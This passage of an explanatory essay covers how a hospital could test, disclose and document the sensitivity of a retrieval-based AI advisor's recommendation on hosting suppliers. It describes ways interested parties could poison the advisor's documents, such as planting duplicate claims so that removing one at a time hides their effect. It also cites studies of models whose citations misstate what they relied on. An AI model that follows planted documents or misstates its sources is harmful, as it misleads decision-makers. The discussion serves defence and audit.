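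If B loses only in the sets that include one new claim, such as that the second supplier's nearest data centre has closed, staff should check whether the claim is true and rerun the test with the correct information.

The board should decide which priorities are reasonable before it sees the results. If its members agree that cost deserves between 30% and 50% of the weight, the switching point of 57% lies outside their range and the advisor can recommend B over A without conditions. If some members would go up to 60%, the advisor should recommend B only on the condition that cost gets less than 57% of the weight. If the board set the range afterwards, someone who already favours B could dismiss the weights that favour A as unreasonable.

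One objection is that interested parties could exploit the first step. The current supplier, for example, may benefit from delay and could publish enough material to make the recommendation unstable, so that the board receives a list of options and puts off the decision. Controls on who may add documents would help. Including "keep the present contract" among the options would also help, because the board would then see the downsides of delay.

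The rule has a more serious weakness when a decision is urgent. Suppose the company that runs the hospital's booking system announces on Friday night that it will shut down on Monday. Supplier A can take over in two days, the two-supplier arrangement needs two weeks, and in-house hosting needs months. The advisor's recommendation still switches between A and B depending on which documents it retrieves, so under the rule it should set out the options. But every day after Monday without a decision is another day of paper bookings. The rule assumes that setting out options does no harm, which is true only when the board has time to consider them.

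The hospital can handle most of this by splitting the question. For Monday, the advisor should recommend the option that will work in time and is easiest to undo, perhaps a three-month contract with A. It should set out the options for the next five years separately. Staff won't have time to build ten sets of documents over a weekend, but they can remove each of the five passages in turn and rerun the question within minutes, which would at least show whether the advice depends on a single source.

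If A will accept only a five-year contract, the choice is hard to undo, and the duty director has to compare two weeks of paper bookings with five years of dependence on one supplier. The advisor should still name a provisional option and the fact most likely to overturn it, because someone has to choose by Monday. If A agrees to three months, the board should set a date for the longer decision when it approves the contract. Moving again will be expensive, so staying with A could otherwise become permanent without anyone having chosen it.

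## Telling decision-makers how far the advice depends on its sources

Whichever kind of answer the hospital chooses, the board won't know what the tests found unless someone tells it. In those tests, the advisor recommended B in 16 of 20 runs without documents, but in only 7 of 20 after reading five documents that favoured a single supplier. A page with a recommendation, five citations and the words "80% confident" doesn't show this shift. A sensitivity disclosure would, because it describes how the advice changes with different documents, wording or priorities.

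### What citations and confidence figures leave out

Citations don't always show which documents the model used. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that for up to 57% of citations, the model had not genuinely relied on the cited document. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found a share of roughly one in seven for questions based on Wikipedia. Rewarding search agents for correct answers during training did not lower that share. Even when the advisor did rely on the document it cites, the board can't learn from the citation what the advisor would have recommended after reading other documents.

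Staff can score the confidence figure on a forecast against the outcome, but nobody can check an 80% attached to the hosting recommendation. That figure may still indicate how strongly the model leans towards B, though the board would learn more from hearing what makes the model lean the other way.

### Testing a single recommendation

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, developed a way to test one recommendation when there is no right answer to compare it with. They borrow the word "warrant" from philosophy, where it means roughly how well supported a belief is, and grade a recommendation by how widely its support extends. The hospital examples here are invented:

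| Category | Where the recommendation has support | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| No Warrant | Not even for the question as asked | The advice switches between A and B when the options change places |
| Conditional Warrant | For the question as asked, but not in every reasonable narrower case | B for hospital groups, but A for groups with very few engineers |
| Basic Warrant | In every reasonable narrower case as well, but not in every wider or related one | B for every kind of hospital group, but A for small clinics |
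| Strong Warrant | In all of these | B for hospitals, clinics and town councils alike |

Nobody can observe warrant directly, so Vardi and Sedoc estimate it from the model's behaviour and call the result a reliance certificate. They first record which of two options the model recommends, then run four kinds of test:

1. Repetition: send the same prompt ten more times.
2. Rewording: swap the order of the options, ask which one is worse instead of better, do both at once, or replace a word with a near-synonym.
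3. Narrower cases: ask about eight more specific versions of the situation.
4. Wider cases: ask about eight broader or related situations.

A recommendation that reverses even once under repetition or rewording gets No Warrant. One that passes both tests gets Conditional Warrant if it reverses in a narrower case, Basic Warrant if it reverses only in a wider case, and Strong Warrant if it never reverses. Good results on later tests can't make up for a failure on an earlier one.

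A reversal in a narrower case is not necessarily a fault. If the advice changes to A for groups with very few engineers, the board knows to count its engineers before relying on B. The test can therefore identify conditions to attach to the recommendation.

Vardi and Sedoc tried the certificate on 100 questions about 22 everyday and professional topics, such as whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the variants, and the researchers showed 24 of them to 18 people. For 23, the majority agreed that the variant was of the intended kind. The results depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations got No Warrant on 25 questions and Strong Warrant on 36, while recommendations from Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, got No Warrant on 81.

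Another 40 questions, on subjects such as hiring and sourcing, came in ten groups of four, with one question in each group meant for each category. Experts wrote five of the groups and reviewed the other five. The table shows the average category that four of the six tested models received, from 0 for No Warrant to 3 for Strong:

| Model | Meant as No Warrant | Meant as Conditional | Meant as Basic | Meant as Strong | Exact matches |
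|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 30% |

The averages rise in the right order, but GPT-4.1 nano barely beat the 25% accuracy expected from random labels, and even the best model chose the wrong category on 16 of the 40 questions. These errors matter more to a board than the averages, since the board will read one label for one decision.

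The researchers also compared the certificate with human agreement. About 21 people answered each of the 100 questions, and the researchers calculated

consensus = |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers choosing each option. If 15 people out of 20 choose the same one, consensus is (15 − 5) / 20 = 0.5. Questions with stronger warrant tended to have higher consensus in all seven models. The rank correlations for six of them ranged from 0.37 to 0.59, and only Llama 3.1 8B's, at 0.15, was not statistically significant. Rewording contributed most of the extra information beyond repetition. The wider cases added nothing significant for any single model, although few questions got far enough for that test to matter. A board that is deciding only for its own hospitals could probably skip them.

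However, consensus is a rough measure. When people were asked whether coal or solar power does more environmental harm for the same amount of energy, their consensus score was only 0.27, which suggests that some of them were mistaken.

The models' stated confidence was related to how warranted their answers were, but it was not the same thing. When asked whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 tickets for a 1,000-seat venue, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both stated 100% confidence in their answers, then reversed them when the question was repeated and reworded. Claude Haiku 4.5 stated only 45% confidence in its choice between Spanish and Russian, but never reversed it.

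According to the abstract, the certificate captures information beyond stated confidence. The detailed results support this for five of the seven models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, adding the certificate to stated confidence raised the share of variation in consensus explained only from 20.2% to 23.4% (p = 0.063). A hospital with a strong model might reasonably question doing thirty extra runs when one run gives it a confidence figure. The better argument for the extra runs is that a reversal points to a cause that staff can investigate, such as the order of the options or a shortage of engineers.

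The rule is also very strict. If each variant reverses by chance 5% of the time, the probability that eight independent variants all pass is

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

A recommendation that holds in every narrower case would still get Conditional Warrant about a third of the time. The probability of passing all thirty or so runs is only about 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations got Strong Warrant on all ten questions that the experts meant to deserve it, so strong models seem to make fewer chance reversals than this on clear questions. The hosting question is closer, so chance reversals are more likely. Asking each variant three times and taking the majority answer would raise the chance of passing the narrower cases from 66% to about 94%, but would take three times as many runs.

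Errors in the other direction are harder to catch. The eight variants may not include the one that matters, and Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could receive Strong Warrant for everything. Gemma 4-e4b recommended hybrid working in every one of Usman's trials, and that recommendation might well have passed.

### Adding a test of the documents

None of these tests varies the retrieved documents. For a RAG advisor, it would make sense to add a fifth test that does, between rewording and narrower cases. This addition is an inference from the experiments on documents, and Vardi and Sedoc did not test it.

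Staff would run the same question with each of the ten balanced sets proposed earlier. If the advisor recommends a different option with more than one set, and no important new fact explains the change, the recommendation should get No Warrant, as it would after failing the rewording test. The hospital's situation is the same in every run, and only the documents the search happened to return are different.

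They should also keep the documents the same during the other four tests. With the search switched on, a question about "hospital groups with few engineers" would retrieve different passages than the original question did, and staff could not tell whether the detail about engineers or the new passages had changed the answer.

### Finding the documents that matter

If the recommendation does depend on its documents, the board will want to know which ones. Asking the advisor is unreliable, as Naphade's experiment showed, so staff have to remove documents and see what happens. The usual measure is

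influence of document i = log P(answer given all documents) − log P(answer given all except i)

where P is the probability that the model gives its original answer. A document has a large influence if the answer becomes much less likely without it. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, note that this takes one model run for each source plus one with everything included. The hospital probably can't see its model's probabilities, but it can count recommendations instead. With five passages and 20 runs for each condition, that means 6 × 20 = 120 runs, which is a small job.

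Testing every sentence of a long report can take too much computation. Liu and colleagues made the calculation up to 300 times faster by combining several shortcuts. One removes whole paragraphs first, then tests individual sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. Another uses a small model as a stand-in for a large one from the same family. The stand-in worked well on questions with factual answers, but models from one family can respond quite differently to the same past cases, so the hospital should be wary of relying on a smaller model. *ContextCite* (2024) removes random combinations of sources and estimates each source's influence from the pattern of results. In one example, 32 such removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

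Removing documents one at a time has a more serious weakness. Suppose two of the five passages are a consultancy's report on outages and a trade article that repeats it, while the other three mostly favour A. Staff might get these invented results:

| Removed | Runs recommending B, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 |
| The consultancy's report | 15 |
| The trade article | 16 |
| Both | 8 |

Together, the two passages account for half of the recommendations for B, but anyone who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

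Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this happens with long documents such as financial reports, which tend to give the same figure in a chart, a paragraph and a summary. They took questions that four models had answered correctly and covered the place where the answer key located the fact. For 41% to 56% of the questions, the model still answered correctly, but failed once the researchers had covered every copy they knew of. Each model had only 25 to 32 questions, and the researchers ensured that every fact had a copy, so the percentages don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use. They do show that removing one passage at a time can be a badly misleading test when a document repeats the fact.

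A method called the Shapley value deals with this by averaging a document's effect over every possible order of adding the documents. In the example, the consultancy's report adds 8 runs when it comes before the article and 1 when it comes after, so its share is (8 + 1) / 2 = 4.5. The article's share is (7 + 0) / 2 = 3.5. An exact calculation for all five passages requires testing 32 combinations, and ten passages would require 1,024. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) also warns against assuming that the documents are independent, since those retrieved for one question tend to overlap.

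With five passages, it is easier for staff to read them, group any that share a source or repeat a claim, and remove each group together. They should also try removing an unrelated passage of similar length instead, to check that shortening the text doesn't change the answer by itself. Staff will learn only that the recommendation depends on the consultancy's claim. Yuan and colleagues point out that removing passages cannot reveal which copy of the claim the model relied on.

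### How people respond to citations, uncertainty and reasons

A disclosure is useful only if it changes how the board reads the advice, and people don't always respond sensibly to information about sources. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults AI-written answers to nine questions, including whether more gun control would reduce crime. People trusted the answers more when they came with references, and invalid references raised trust as much as valid ones did. The effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions. These did not include the questions on gun control, immigration, healthcare or taxes, on which many people presumably already had firm opinions.

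In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. According to the abstract, even random citations raised trust, but the evidence for this is weak. Answers with random citations scored only an estimated 0.13 points or so higher than answers with none, and when people had looked at the random citations, they trusted the answers no more than those without citations.

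The more worrying result for a hospital is that people checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), even though moving the mouse over a citation counted as checking. Those who checked reported less trust, but they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources made them rely less on the wrong ones. A reader can catch a wrong answer by following a link to a page that contradicts it. The hosting recommendation contains no error of this kind, so the board can't expect the same benefit from its five citations.

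When Li and Aral coloured the parts of an answer in which the AI had low confidence, people trusted the answer less and spent less time evaluating it. Trust fell even when the colouring also marked high-confidence passages. A board should trust an uncertain recommendation less, but it should also spend longer evaluating it. The colours showed that the AI was unsure, but not what people could do about it. A disclosure that names a report to check might work better, but none of these experiments tested one.

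People also care about the reasons behind advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 121 people about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma. One recommended the choice the person's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same choice but argued from the competing value. The third argued from the person's values for the opposite choice.

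When asked which advisor they would consult, people chose the last one 40% of the time, the one that matched them on both counts 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. When they picked advisors for new tasks, none of the three had a clear lead. People were also less willing to use any advisor as it gained more control. They declined in 12% of cases when it would only give advice, and in 38% when it would act for them.

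The questionnaire measured general values, so the "favoured" choice may not have been the one the person would have made. Family dilemmas are also very different from hosting contracts. Still, the result gives some reason to think that board members would tolerate a recommendation they dislike if it starts from their own priorities. The data-protection lead may pay more attention to "B gives you less control than C, but more than you have now" than to another paragraph about resilience. The risk is that a supplier could also learn to argue for its product from whatever the board cares about.

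### What intelligence analysts and climate scientists do

Other advisers have had to report uncertain judgments to busy people for decades. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for written analysis in US intelligence agencies, covers much of what a sensitivity disclosure contains. Under the 2015 version, analysts should describe the quality of their sources, indicate which ones matter most to the main judgments, separate evidence from assumptions, and explain what would follow if an important assumption proved wrong.

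The directive gives probability words fixed meanings, so that "likely" means 55% to 80%. It separates likelihood from the analyst's confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning, and forbids analysts to combine the two in one sentence. For example, an analyst might think an attack is unlikely but have little confidence in that judgment because it rests on a single informant.

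The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, makes a similar distinction. Under its 2010 guidance, authors judge confidence by the strength of the evidence and the degree of agreement. Judging the two separately would be a good habit for the hospital, whose documents may agree only because they share a source.

A drawback of fixed vocabularies is that readers don't know them. On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means at least 66%, so the word covers different ranges in the two systems. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) found that readers took the panel's terms to be less extreme than the panel intended. The hospital should therefore report counts, such as 16 runs out of 20, and leave out words such as "robust".

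The hospital has one advantage over both groups, which is that its staff can measure how much a report affected the advice. Vardi and Sedoc observe that a model can answer each version of a question in a separate session, without any influence from the others. A human analyst can't forget a report and judge the question afresh, and so can only estimate how much it mattered.

### A disclosure for the hospital's board

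With invented results, the disclosure might read:

> The advisor recommends B, splitting our systems between two suppliers. It chose B in 16 of 20 runs, and in nine of ten tests with other balanced sets of documents. When we removed two documents that both draw on a report by a consultancy that sells two-supplier migrations, it chose B in only 8 of 20 runs. A is the better choice if avoiding an hour of outage is worth less than £75,000 to you. C is better if you give control over data more than a third of the weight. We found little independent evidence on in-house hosting. These tests measure only how easily the advice changes, so they cannot show that B is right.

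This takes less than a minute to read, and most of it gives the board something to do. Someone can ask the consultancy how it counted outages, members can argue about the £75,000, and anyone who favours C can ask for better evidence before the vote. The board would be right to ignore a notice that "AI-generated advice may vary depending on sources", because that is equally true of every question the advisor answers.

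The disclosure should appear directly below the recommendation so that the board receives both at the same time. Most people in the experiment by Choi and colleagues did not correct their first decision when new evidence arrived, so a disclosure sent a week later may come too late.

### What to keep on file

The board needs only the short version, but someone may later have to explain the decision to an auditor, a losing bidder or a new chief executive. *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is*, an essay from the research group TAIRC, argues that an institution can inspect a RAG answer only if it has kept enough to reconstruct how the system produced it. For the hosting decision, that would include:

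| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The question as typed, any rewritten search query and the standing instructions | Small changes in wording can alter both the search and the advice |
| The model's name, version and settings, and the date | The provider may update or withdraw the model |
| The retrieved passages in order, with a dated copy of the document store | Staff may later edit or delete the originals |
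| The full answer and the disclosure the board read | Minutes often record only the conclusion |
| All test results, including inconclusive ones, and who chose the test documents | Otherwise someone could keep only the reassuring results |
| Who made the decision, when and for what reasons | The advisor can't be responsible for it |

Staff should save the answers themselves rather than count on being able to run the question again. Vardi and Sedoc lost access to two of their seven models before they finished their study.

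Ordinary procurement law is more likely to require such a file than any law about AI. The UK's Procurement Act 2023 requires public buyers to keep enough records to explain the important decisions in awarding a contract, and generally to keep them for at least three years. The EU's 2014 procurement directive imposes a similar duty with the same minimum period. Neither law has specific provisions on AI advisors, but a public hospital that relied on one would struggle to explain its choice without the advice and the documents behind it. A private hospital group may have no equivalent duty.

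The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants but not choosing a hosting supplier, so the duty may apply to only some of an institution's AI advisors. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, so institutions should check which date now applies. In the United States, the standards agency NIST has published a voluntary profile for generative AI. According to *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is*, the profile treats adding retrieval to a model as a change that calls for documentation and a new risk assessment.

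### Disclosures that people ignore or abuse

People who look at one citation in ten may not read a disclosure either. Keeping it short will help a little, but giving the board a task that requires reading the disclosure will help more. The chair could ask each member whether an hour of outage is worth more or less than £75,000 and record the answers in the minutes. If nobody has a view, the board isn't ready to vote, whatever the advisor recommends.

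Disclosures can also help people avoid blame. If B goes badly, the staff can say they warned the board, and the board can reply that the software recommended it. Vague warnings are especially convenient for this because they protect whoever wrote them without informing anyone. A specific disclosure makes the excuse harder to use, because once the minutes show that the board knew about the consultancy's interest and went ahead, its members have to defend their own reasoning. A determined chief executive can still blame the software, but others can cite the minutes to disagree.

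Manipulation is the hardest of these problems to solve. If a disclosure names the two most influential items, a rival supplier can learn from it what kind of document to plant next time. Someone who understands the tests could plant two versions of the same claim, so that removing either one appears to make no difference. An insider who favours B could choose weak opposing documents for the tests and present the advice as stable, and the board would trust it more than if nobody had tested it.

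The hospital can limit these risks by having someone with no stake in the contract choose the test documents and record the choice before seeing any results. It can also keep the details of influential documents from bidders until it has awarded the contract, though a public body may have to release them afterwards. Withholding the details from the board as well would do little more to stop bidders learning them, since anyone who can question the advisor can work out much of the same information by trial and error.
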